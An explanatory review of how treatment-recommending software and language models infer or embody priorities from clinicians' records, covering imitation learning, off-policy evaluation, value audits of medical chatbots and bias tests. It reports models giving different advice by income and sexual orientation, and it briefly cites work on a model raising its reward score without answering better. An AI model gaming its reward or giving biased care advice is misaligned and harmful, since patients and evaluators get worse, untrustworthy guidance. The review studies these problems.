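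An unusual record can also have an innocent cause. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* examines the possibility that emergency doctors provide different amounts of care because they take on different kinds of patients. A doctor who picks up patients with chest pain will order more heart tests than a colleague who prefers patients with toe pain. An audit should at least compare patients with the same complaint, though it may still miss differences in how ill they were.

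Good evidence about doctors in general can't settle an individual case either. In the fee example, the clinic treated 575 of every 1,000 patients after the increase, 75 more than before. If nobody lost treatment as a result, only 75 of the 575, or 13%, were treated because of the increase. A lawyer who picked one of the 575 at random and accused the doctor of operating for money would be wrong 87% of the time, even though the increase changed the clinic's behaviour.

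How much evidence a hospital needs should depend on what it intends to do. An unusual pattern is enough reason to read some charts and ask the doctor for an explanation. Retraining calls for evidence of a specific mistake, which the doctor's own estimates of risk might reveal. An accusation of deliberate overtreatment needs evidence of what the doctor knew at the time. The hospital could support it by showing that the doctor's practice changed when the fee did, that colleagues with similar patients but different pay did not change theirs, and that independent reviewers could find no medical reason for the treatment. But this would mainly establish a motive, and the doctor might still have believed that the patients would benefit. A note in which the doctor wrote that a patient did not need a stent, followed by a bill for one, would be much stronger evidence than any score inferred from the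 doctor's other patients.

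## Treatment recommenders trained on clinicians' decisions

Developers of treatment software use the same records to produce advice. They can train a model to copy clinicians' usual choices, infer clinicians' goals and find the treatments that best serve those goals, or find the treatments that lead to the best recorded outcomes. If developers mistake the effect of a fee or a shortage for medical judgement, the software can repeat that mistake for every patient it advises on.

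| | Copy the usual choice | Optimise inferred goals | Optimise recorded outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Patients' characteristics and treatments | The same, plus a model of how treatment changes a patient's condition | Patients' characteristics, treatments and outcomes |
| Training target | Match the recorded treatments | Find a reward function that explains the treatments, then earn as much of that reward as possible | Achieve the best expected outcome, such as survival |
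| Output | The treatment clinicians would probably have chosen | The treatment that scores highest on the inferred goal | The treatment with the best estimated outcome |
| Characteristic failure | Repeats clinicians' errors and their non-medical reasons | Goes to extremes when the goal omits something clinicians cared about | Mistakes differences between patients for effects of treatment |

After its fee rose, the clinic described earlier treated 57.5% of suitable patients instead of 50%. A copying model that recommends the most common choice would now recommend the procedure to all suitable patients. A model of the clinic's goals would wrongly indicate that the clinic had come to value the procedure more. The fee increase might improve a model of outcomes, because the extra patients got the procedure for a reason unrelated to their health, which makes treated and untreated patients easier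 to compare.

### Copying the usual choice

Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, uses statins to explain what copying, or imitation learning, leaves out. A doctor and patient deciding on a statin need to weigh the chance of a heart attack or stroke with and without the drug, the side effects, and how much the patient minds each of them. If U is a score for how good the result is for the patient, π is a rule for choosing treatment and π₀ is the rule clinicians already follow, the two tasks are:

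- Treating well: choose π to make the expected value of U as high as possible.
- Imitating: choose π to make the difference between π and π₀ as small as possible.

The second task does not involve U. Suppose 700 of 1,000 similar patients get a statin. A model that copies clinicians learns the 70% rate, and it would learn the same rate whether the drug prevented 30 heart attacks among them, prevented none or caused 30. Weisenthal imagines a medical community that prescribes statins by cholesterol level alone. A model trained on that community's decisions would also rely on cholesterol, and nothing in its training would correct it if other facts about the patient mattered more.

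Copying clinicians' decisions is still reasonable where clinicians choose well. Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* that standardising common treatment patterns can reduce variation and share the expertise of many clinicians. If 80% of doctors choose correctly for a certain kind of patient, a model that follows the majority will be right for all such patients.

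But a copying model can also do worse than the clinicians it copies. In Benac and colleagues' example of the missing blood pressure readings, the doctors were always right, but a model that recommended the more common treatment to everyone would be wrong for a quarter of patients.

Developers often judge treatment recommenders by how well they match clinicians' decisions. In *Imitation learning for clinical decision support in pediatric ECMO*, Golivand Darvishvand, Skinner and colleagues (2026) studied 78 children in Dallas who were on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a form of life support for failing hearts or lungs. For each hour, three kinds of model predicted whether clinicians would raise, lower or leave unchanged each of four quantities. The researchers favoured the model that matched clinicians best and gave the most reliable probabilities. They did not test whether its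 advice would help the children.

The records did not show the clinicians' adjustments directly, so the researchers inferred them from changes in measurements. They counted a rise of more than 25 mmHg in a child's arterial oxygen pressure as a decision to raise it. But the child's lungs might simply have improved, so the models may have learned to copy some changes that no clinician chose.

Close agreement with doctors' decisions can also hide dangerous advice. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) compared two models trained on data from sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. One copied doctors' doses of fluid and vasopressors, and had access to earlier doses when predicting the next. The other had no access to earlier doses, and its training also rewarded better outcomes. The copying model predicted doses far more accurately,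 with an error of 0.0098 against 0.0742.

Ren and Liao then raised the patients' lactate in the data and left everything else unchanged. High lactate is a danger sign that guidelines use to direct more intensive treatment. The second model recommended about 10% more treatment, but the copying model recommended about 15% less at moderate to high lactate levels.

Ren and Liao attribute the problem to patients whose doctors had switched from trying to cure them to keeping them comfortable. Doctors withdraw vasopressors from such patients even though their lactate is high. This explanation is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it because the data do not record the change of plan. The altered patients were also unrealistic, because their lactate level was changed but their earlier doses were not. Whatever the cause, the copying model's low error did not reveal the problem.

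### Language models trained on medical notes

A developer could also train a language model to imitate clinicians' notes. Weisenthal describes a model that learns to write the clinician's plan from the patient's history, test results and the clinician's assessment. For a smoker with high cholesterol and a family history of heart disease, that plan might recommend a statin. The training target is still the clinician's choice, expressed in words. If clinicians follow a guideline that suits some patients badly, the model will learn to give those patients the same unsuitable advice.

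Clinical notes can contain reasons that tabular data omit, such as a patient's refusal, so training on notes could reduce the problem of unrecorded information. But a doctor's reason for a choice does not show that the choice helped the patient.

Weisenthal warns that such a model would use medical vocabulary well and could appear to practise evidence-based medicine, an appearance he calls "a facade", because clinicians discuss evidence in their notes. Patients are sensibly sceptical when a doctor recommends a statin because of a risk calculator's result, but Weisenthal thinks they are less sceptical of "artificial intelligence", which can be wrong in much the same ways.

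He suggests using follow-up notes to find out what helped. Developers could look ten years past each statin decision for heart attacks and side effects, and for how the patient experienced them. They could then train the model to maximise

expected benefit to the patient − λ × (distance from clinicians' usual choices)

The number λ sets how closely the model must follow usual practice. If λ is zero, the model optimizes only for the benefit, and if λ is very large, it copies usual practice.

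Estimating a treatment's benefit is as hard for developers of treatment recommenders as it is for medical researchers. These developers cannot ethically give patients statins at random outside a trial, whereas chatbot developers can test different answers to see which ones users prefer.

### When an inferred goal is worse than copying

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from clinicians' decisions, so nobody has to measure benefit. Optimising that goal can improve on copying the decisions, because it removes the clinicians' inconsistency. It can also be much worse, as in a hypothetical case where a painkiller slows breathing but the database records pain and not breathing.

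| Dose | Patients given it | Pain relief (points) | Harm to breathing (points) | Net benefit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 80% | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| High | 10% | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Suppose an analyst assumes that the clinicians' reward is a weight times pain relief. The clinicians achieve 2.8 points of relief on average, compared with 2.3 if they had picked doses at random, so fitting the soft-optimal rule to their choices gives relief a positive weight of about 0.18 per point. The high dose relieves the most pain, so software that optimises this reward will recommend it for every patient.

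Copying the clinicians' mix of doses gives an average net benefit of 1.4 points, and copying their most common choice gives 2, but optimising the inferred goal gives −2. To protect patients' breathing, the clinicians rarely used the high dose, but the analyst's model treats this restraint as inconsistency.

The analyst could catch this error by comparing the fitted model with the data, because the model predicts that 43% of patients will get the high dose when only 10% did. A more flexible reward function, with a separate value for each dose, would exactly match how often clinicians chose each one and would score the standard dose highest. But for a single decision like this one, optimising that reward leads to the clinicians' most common choice, which the analyst could have copied without inferring a reward.

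#### A goal that leaves out survival

Researchers can make the same kind of omission when they choose the goal themselves. In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids and three kinds of sedative. One policy aimed only to reduce pain. The other also aimed to prevent deaths up to 30 days after discharge, and counted a death as ten times as bad as the worst possible pain throughout the stay. The researchers chose both goals rather than inferring them from clinicians' behaviour.

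For each patient, the researchers measured how closely the clinicians' doses agreed with each policy. Closer agreement with the pain-only policy was associated with less pain but higher mortality (correlation 0.119). Closer agreement with the joint policy was associated with less pain and lower mortality (correlation −0.316). The policies differed most for patients with many other illnesses. The pain-only policy gave these patients more opioids and less of the sedative propofol, while the joint policy did the reverse.

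These results do not show that either policy would change how many patients die. Suppose software recommends a low dose for everyone, while clinicians give a low dose to mild cases, of whom 5% die, and a high dose to severe cases, of whom 40% die. Mortality will be much lower among patients whose dose matched the recommendation, even if the dose has no effect on survival. Something similar could have happened here, because the pain-only policy's doses resembled those that clinicians give to patients with many illnesses, who are more likely to die anyway. The joint policy's doses differed more from clinicians' doses the more illnesses a patient had.

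Romero-Hernández and Camara acknowledge that confounding by indication may affect their results and call them preliminary. The study supports the warning that a policy aimed at pain relief can recommend treatments associated with more deaths. It does not show a policy recommending extreme doses, because training penalised departures from the clinicians' doses and both policies stayed close to them.

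Researchers also disagree about which deaths to count. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, argue that software should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If it is penalised when a patient dies 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. The concern is fair, but software that ignores later deaths will also ignore any harm that takes weeks to appear.

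### Learning an objective from discharge summaries

Survival alone is a crude objective, since one survivor may go home well and another may need a ventilator for life. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) looked for a fuller objective in clinicians' discharge summaries. Their study included 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis. They used a language model to score each patient's course from 1 to 5 based on the summaries. A score of 1 meant a rapid death that better care might have prevented, 2 a slower and largely unavoidable death, and 5 a good recovery. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the model's scores agreed with theirs about as well as the clinicians' scores agreed with one another.

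The researchers then trained a reward function to give a higher total reward, R, to stays with better scores. For any two stays i and j, the method takes the probability that i went better to be

exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Pairs got more weight if their scores were further apart and if both summaries contained a lot of information about sepsis treatment. The final step used reinforcement learning to find the doses of fluid and vasopressors that would yield the most reward.

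Patients whose treatment departed further from the resulting policy were more likely to die, but this association was about as strong for a policy trained on survival alone. They also had fewer days free of organ support, and this association was stronger than for any other policy tested. The pattern was similar in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

The organ-support result is weaker evidence than it appears, because a day on vasopressors counts as a day of organ support. The new policy tended to recommend less treatment than the others. Patients who received a lot of vasopressors therefore had treatment that differed most from its recommendations, and they had few support-free days almost by definition. Mortality does not have this problem, and the new objective brought no clear improvement on that measure. Tan and colleagues describe all these findings as associations.

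The objective also comes only partly from the clinicians, who wrote the summaries, while the researchers wrote the five-point scale. The scale ranks an unavoidable death above a preventable one, which makes sense when judging care. But in a reward function, that ranking may credit whatever treatments are typical of long, hopeless illnesses.

### The AI Clinician

Much of this work follows the AI Clinician, a system for choosing fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis. A team led by Matthieu Komorowski presented it in 2018, having trained it on American intensive-care databases. In Imperial BRC's *ai doctor* (2018), a senior member of the team compared the nearly 100,000 patients in its data with the roughly 15,000 an intensive-care doctor sees in a career. The comparison is a little misleading, because a doctor can examine patients and try a different dose, while the system learned only from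 records of what other people did.

*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality in the validation data was significantly lower when prescribers followed the system's suggestions. The data were old records, so the prescribers were not following the suggestions; their doses happened to match them. The comparison has the same weakness as the one in the sedation study, but the review cites it as evidence that such systems exceed clinicians' lifetime experience "by many-fold". HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports similar evidence for a more recent model. In records of nearly 11,000 patients, mortality was lower among those whose care matched the model's recommendations.

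The AI Clinician's team also estimated how many patients would survive if doctors always used its doses. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, criticises the team for relying on one weighting method and not checking the result with a different kind of estimate. Rhee also cites later audits that questioned whether such gains reflect real benefit.

### Off-policy evaluation

Estimating from old records how patients would have fared under a different treatment rule is called **off-policy evaluation**. The simplest method gives more weight to patients who happened to get the treatment that the new rule favours. For a single decision, the weight is

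weight = (probability of the patient's treatment under the new rule) / (its probability under usual care)

Suppose clinicians gave a high dose to 10 of 100 similar patients and a low dose to the other 90. A new rule would give each dose to half the patients.

| Dose | Patients | Survivors | Probability under usual care | Probability under new rule | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 8 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
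| Low | 90 | 63 | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |

Under usual care, 71 of the 100 patients survived. The weighted number of survivors is 8 × 5 + 63 × 0.56, or about 75, so the new rule should raise survival to 75%. However, half of the total weight comes from ten patients. If one more of them had died, the estimate would have fallen to 70%, slightly worse than usual care.

Researchers measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is about 36, so the 100 patients provide roughly as much information about the new rule as 36 patients treated under it would. If the rule gave everyone the high dose, the effective sample size would be 10. If clinicians had never given the high dose, the records would contain no information about it.

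This problem is common in intensive care. In the data behind *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time. Any estimate of how well a rule that uses them more often would perform has to rely on the remaining 15%, when the patients were probably sicker. If the records do not show how much sicker, the weights cannot correct for the difference.

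#### Long courses of treatment

The problem gets much worse over a course of treatment, because the weights multiply. Suppose software recommends a dose every four hours for two days, and at each of the 12 decisions clinicians have a 50% chance of choosing the same dose. Only about one patient in 4,096 will receive the recommended dose every time, and that patient will have a weight of 4,096.

Many studies use weighted importance sampling, which divides the weighted total of the outcomes by the sum of the weights. This keeps the estimate within a sensible range but doesn't make up for having few patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout. If there is only one such patient, the estimated survival rate is 100% if that patient lived and 0% if the patient died.

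*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 1 out of 500 test patients for one sepsis policy learned by a neural network, even with a limit on extreme weights. *MEDR*, in which a language model wrote the reward functions, reports that its policies scored 60% to 77% higher than clinicians' for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis. Those scores came from weighted importance sampling, so they are weak evidence of benefit unless enough patients received treatment close to what the policies recommended.

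The weights can also be wrong because they depend on an estimate of what clinicians would do. Matsson and colleagues found that simple models of clinicians' choices fitted substantially worse when they left out the patient's history. Incomplete records are another source of error. In the sepsis data used by *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025), about 72% of patients lacked a full 48 hours of treatment records, mostly because they had left intensive care early. Those patients were presumably recovering, so dropping them from the analysis would bias estimates of how well patients do.

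#### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting them

Another option is to train a model to predict how patients would fare under the new rule. The model can make predictions even for treatments that clinicians rarely chose, but only by extrapolating from other patients. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a doubly robust estimate, which combines the two approaches by using weighted outcomes to correct the model's predictions. Little data is available for this correction when few patients received the recommended treatment.

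Rhee relied mainly on prediction to evaluate rules for prescribing clot-preventing drugs to 44,894 Korean stroke patients, since weighting would have left an effective sample of only about 94. One learned rule appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101 on disability after three months (p = 0.0002). Rhee then used each patient's condition before treatment to predict their disability, and subtracted that prediction from the actual outcome. The gain fell to 0.0025 and could easily have been chance (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, the same adjustment reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

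Subtracting a prediction made before treatment should not have changed a sound estimate of which drug is better or by how much, because that prediction is the same whichever drug the patient gets. The original gains were therefore probably due to poor adjustment for how ill the patients were at the start. They were also tiny, since one point on the seven-level disability scale equals 0.167.

Rhee accepts that the subtraction may have removed as much as 27% of any real effect. The hospitals also followed guidelines closely, which left little room for improvement, so learned rules might still be useful elsewhere. The study does show that a result can have a very small p-value and be wrong in this way.

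### What prospective studies have shown

A more reliable way to test whether advice helps is to give it to some clinicians and not others, then compare their patients' outcomes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, reviewed work through 2025 and found many treatment policies developed from old records but few prospective evaluations. Studies of health apps more often assigned advice at random, but many measured short-term changes in behaviour rather than lasting health. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* similarly concludes that most evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment is retrospective.

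In 2018, the AI Clinician's team planned to test it in British hospitals. The registry entry for one later study, *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations*, lists 15 planned participants. A second study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), ran the system in real time in intensive care and had a planned enrollment of 64. Both were observational studies, which can show whether the software works on a ward and whether doctors find its suggestions sensible, but they were too small to show whether it saves lives.

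Prospective evidence is stronger for software that warns of sepsis without recommending doses. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of one such system, TREWS, across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. But clinicians decided which alerts to act on, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Even if early warnings save lives, that would not show whether software can choose the right dose.

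Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested how doctors respond to advice that is often wrong. In the records of 6,928 sepsis patients, their system's recommendations appeared better than the original decisions overall, but the system performed significantly worse in complex cases. They then asked 228 American critical-care physicians to make six complex decisions about patients described to them, with one of three types of advice.

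Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. Always following the recommendation would have given them the best treatment only 31.8% of the time, so they often improved on poor advice. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment 42.9% of the time. *Influence of AI Information on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), a conference abstract about the experiment, reports that the AI information moved decisions towards its advice but did not significantly affect the quality of those decisions.

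No patients were at risk in this experiment, and physicians may behave differently on a busy ward. A trial could randomly assign intensive-care units to use the software or not, then compare deaths among all their patients. Comparing only the patients whose doctors took the advice with those whose doctors rejected it would bring back confounding by indication.

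## The priorities behind language models' treatment advice

Researchers can also infer priorities from the treatment advice that language models give. A language model is in some ways easier to study than a physician. Its advice isn't affected by fees it could earn or by supplies running out. The researcher also writes all the patient information it receives, so the data aren't missing any bedside observations. A researcher can give a model the same case ten times, whereas a physician would probably recognise the case and repeat the first answer.

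In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied what models recommend when a medical question has no single right answer. They considered four standard values in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating patients and the public fairly).

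### How the cases were built

Each of the 50 cases describes a patient and two options that a reasonable physician could recommend. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks needs a ventilator and has severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She could survive, perhaps with serious disability. Her parents want all treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that it is disproportionate. The two options are to continue intensive care or to provide comfort care.

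Tags show whether each option promotes, violates or does not affect each value. Rules excluded cases in which one option was clearly better overall. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases and proposed the tags. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the answer depended more on medical evidence than on values. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, so the kinds of dilemmas it generates may have influenced the results.

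Twenty-five US physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, each answered every case once. The researchers put each case to 12 models ten times each, using a setting that lets the answers vary. They told each model to advise as an experienced physician and choose one option.

### Consistent models and divided physicians

Chandak and colleagues measured consistency with entropy. If p is the share of answers that favour one option, the entropy is

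H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1, the maximum, when a model chooses each option five times, 0.47 when it chooses one option nine times and the other once, and 0 when it chooses the same option all ten times.

Eleven of the 12 models had a median entropy of zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, the entropy of an 18-to-7 split. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' averaged −0.005.

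The physicians' entropy reflects differences between people, while a model's reflects differences between its own repeated answers. The results show that repeated answers from one model will not reproduce the range of opinion among physicians. They do not show that models are more rigid than individual physicians, because each physician answered only once and might have been just as consistent over ten attempts.

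The consistency does not seem to depend on exact wording. Chandak and colleagues tested three models by rewording the parts of each case that expressed values. Fewer than 9% of answers then differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. When they reversed a value, for example by making a patient prefer the other treatment, 23% differed. The models evidently respond to the values in a case, although they usually kept their recommendation even after a reversal. Keeping it can be reasonable, because other considerations may still favour the same option.

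The models' written explanations usually discussed values on both sides, so a patient would read arguments for each option, but the conclusion would almost always be the same.

### Estimating the priorities

To estimate priorities, the researchers used a version of the logistic rule:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. Each Δ, from −2 to 2, is how much better the first option serves a value than the second does, and each w is the weight the decision-maker gives that value. Suppose the first option prevents harm but overrides the patient's wishes, and the second respects those wishes but allows the harm. Then Δ_N is 2 and Δ_A is −2. With weights of 0.5 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for autonomy, the log-odds are 0.6, so the decision-maker chooses the first option 65% of the time.

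The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a value = exp(w / 0.262) / (sum of the same term for all four values)

They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The table shows the results for all the physicians as a group and for four of the models.

| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
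|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Eight of the 12 models were within the range of variation among individual physicians, measured by distance from the pooled profile. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro. The models also differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

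However, 17 of the 25 physicians gave autonomy more weight than any model did, and six models gave it less weight than any physician did. A group of models can therefore be diverse overall and still underrepresent an opinion that is common among physicians.

The exact percentages are less reliable. Eight physicians who had helped build or approve the cases tagged them again without seeing the original tags, and any two of them agreed on only 59% of tags. With the new tags, the most important value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less.

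The shares also depend on steepness, which is how closely a decision-maker follows its priorities. If the weight on autonomy exceeds the weight on justice by 0.2, autonomy gets 2.1 times the share of justice. For a decision-maker with the same priorities who follows them twice as closely, the difference in weights is 0.4 and autonomy gets 4.6 times the share. Some of the difference between models and physicians may therefore come from how consistently they follow their priorities rather than from the priorities themselves. But steepness cannot explain why GPT-5.2 puts autonomy last when the physicians put it first, because changing the steepness does not change the order.

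Priorities can also change when a company updates its model. In July 2026 the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Autonomy's share was 12.0%, about twice its share for GPT-5.2, and the two models' usual recommendations differed in 6 of the 50 cases. A hospital that had approved the older model's priorities would need to check the newer model's too.

### One adviser for many patients

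Suppose 1,000 patients face a dilemma on which a panel of physicians splits 18 to 7. If each patient consulted a random member of the panel, about 720 would hear one recommendation and 280 the other. If they all consulted the same model, probably all 1,000 would hear the same recommendation, even if they asked it for a second opinion.

More than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness questions, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Chandak and colleagues warn that a single widely used model could base its advice to many patients on priorities they do not share, even if those priorities would be unremarkable in one physician.

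Greater consistency might nevertheless be an improvement. Patients seldom know their physician's priorities in advance, so the 280 who hear the minority view may hear it by chance, not because it suits them. Physicians also disagree about questions that have right answers, and patients don't benefit from that variety. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists' agreement on breast biopsies was 75.3% overall but only 48% for borderline abnormal cells. A consistent model would be better if it were right, but if it were wrong, it would repeat its error for every similar patient.

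Researchers could find out how much of the variation in physicians' answers is worth keeping by giving them the same cases again several months later, mixed in with new ones. If many physicians changed their answers, much of the variation would be chance, but if they mostly gave the same answers, it would reflect stable differences in judgement or values.

Even stable differences between models' priorities help patients only if they can find advice that suits them. A trial could record what patients value, then randomly assign them to advice from a physician, one model or several models with different priorities. Researchers could compare how well each patient's treatment fitted those values and how many patients regretted their choice. They should report results separately for patients whose values differ from the single model's, because a good average could hide worse advice for this group.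 If the single model served these patients as well as physicians did, the loss of variety would matter much less.

### Changing the patient but not the illness

A model can be consistent about each patient and still treat groups differently. To test for this, researchers give models the same clinical facts and change only the patient's background. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* describes a 2025 study in which Mahmud Omar's team gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different backgrounds, and collected over 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

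UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others.

GPT-5, a newer model, did no better. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 500 cases, with versions of each case for the same 32 labels and one with no label. For several of the LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening for 100% of patients, while GPT-4o had recommended it for 41–73% of patients in comparable groups.

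#### No detectable bias in pain treatment

Tests of pain treatment gave a very different result. Physicians have often given minority patients less pain relief, so models that learn from medical writing might recommend less for them too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on 56 cases. It described each patient as a man or woman of one of four races, either directly or through a name. Some models ran with several settings, for a total of 24 configurations and 58,080 responses.

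None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Six differences within individual configurations remained significant under a less demanding correction, and all six favoured Black patients. On the 50 clinician-written cases, rated pain differed by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The evidence on opioids is less precise and could not rule out a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often some configurations offered them.

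These findings can both be right. The emergency study covered triage, tests and mental health, and its labels included income, housing and sexual orientation. The pain study varied only race and sex and required short answers in a fixed format. A model may handle race carefully in a question about painkillers and still associate being gay with mental illness. Less obvious cues may matter too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that models applied different standards of care to the same symptoms when the wording hinted at the user's ethnicity.

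#### When a changed answer is only noise

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. When Young and Matthews repeated identical prompts to ministral-3, 16.0% of its decisions about strong opioids changed. When they also changed the patient's name, 18.9% changed. Someone who saw only the second figure might attribute nearly all of those changes to the name.

The choice of name can also mislead. The model gemma3 rated pain slightly lower for a patient called Greg Baker than for patients with any other name, including Todd Walsh, the other name used for White men. If Young and Matthews had used only Greg Baker, the model would have appeared biased against White men.

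Adding almost any description of the patient can change a language model's triage decision. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that some added details often changed the severity rating regardless of their meaning. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a note about current or past substance use changed 26.4% of one model's triage decisions, but a note that the patient did not use substances still changed 13.1%. An analyst should therefore compare the model's decisions under the two notes with each other, not only with its decisions when there is no note.

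A changed recommendation is not always harmful. A doctor may have good reason to keep a homeless patient in hospital if the patient has nowhere safe to recover. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which compared triage decisions for male and female versions of the same patient, describes its results as disagreement rates, "not validated clinical harm estimates". To measure harm, researchers would need to know what care the patient needed or what happened afterwards.

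The choice of model may matter more than the patient's race or sex. In the pain study, models recommended a high opioid dose for the White man in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model. The share differed by about 25 percentage points even between two copies of one model served with different software and numerical precision. A hospital should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, with the same settings.

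### Physicians' ratings as a test and a training signal

Developers also ask physicians to judge models' answers. OpenAI built its HealthBench test with 262 physicians in 60 countries, and the test contains 5,000 health conversations, according to *Introducing HealthBench*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the test has about 48,000 scoring criteria. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores the answers, and its scores match physicians' about as often as physicians' scores match one another.

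Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences in how strict they were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, so replacing a few harsh or lenient raters would do little to reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as in cases without uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Test designers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by supplying the missing facts, although these uncertainty categories explained only about 3% of it.

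OpenAI says physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that their feedback becomes scoring criteria. In one comparison, physicians rated answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model above answers written by other physicians. These ratings do not show whether patients who followed the model's answers would do better. Physicians who overestimate a drug's benefit, as many clinicians in the warfarin survey did, may also approve of advice that overstates it.

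Some developers use scores like these as the reward in training. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) found that reusable criteria worked about as well as criteria people wrote for each question, at much lower cost. In *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), a language model instructed to act as a lead physician writes the criteria.

The weights in such a reward are also a statement of priorities. *MedUPS* (2026) uses another model to score answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria and combines them as

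reward = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

A wrong and incomplete answer earns (2 + 4) / 14, or 43% of the maximum, if it is specific and grounded in the facts of the case. The researchers chose these weights in advance and did not test how other weights would change the trained model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses the related danger that a model will learn to raise its score without giving better answers.

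Training on ratings can also remove variety. Suppose 72% of physicians prefer one option and 28% the other, and each approves only of advice that matches their own view. A model that always recommends the majority's choice gets approval 72% of the time, while one that recommends each option as often as physicians prefer it gets approval only about 60% of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Training for approval therefore rewards giving the same answer every time. This may be one reason the 12 models were so consistent, but Chandak and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

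### Whether a stable choice amounts to a belief

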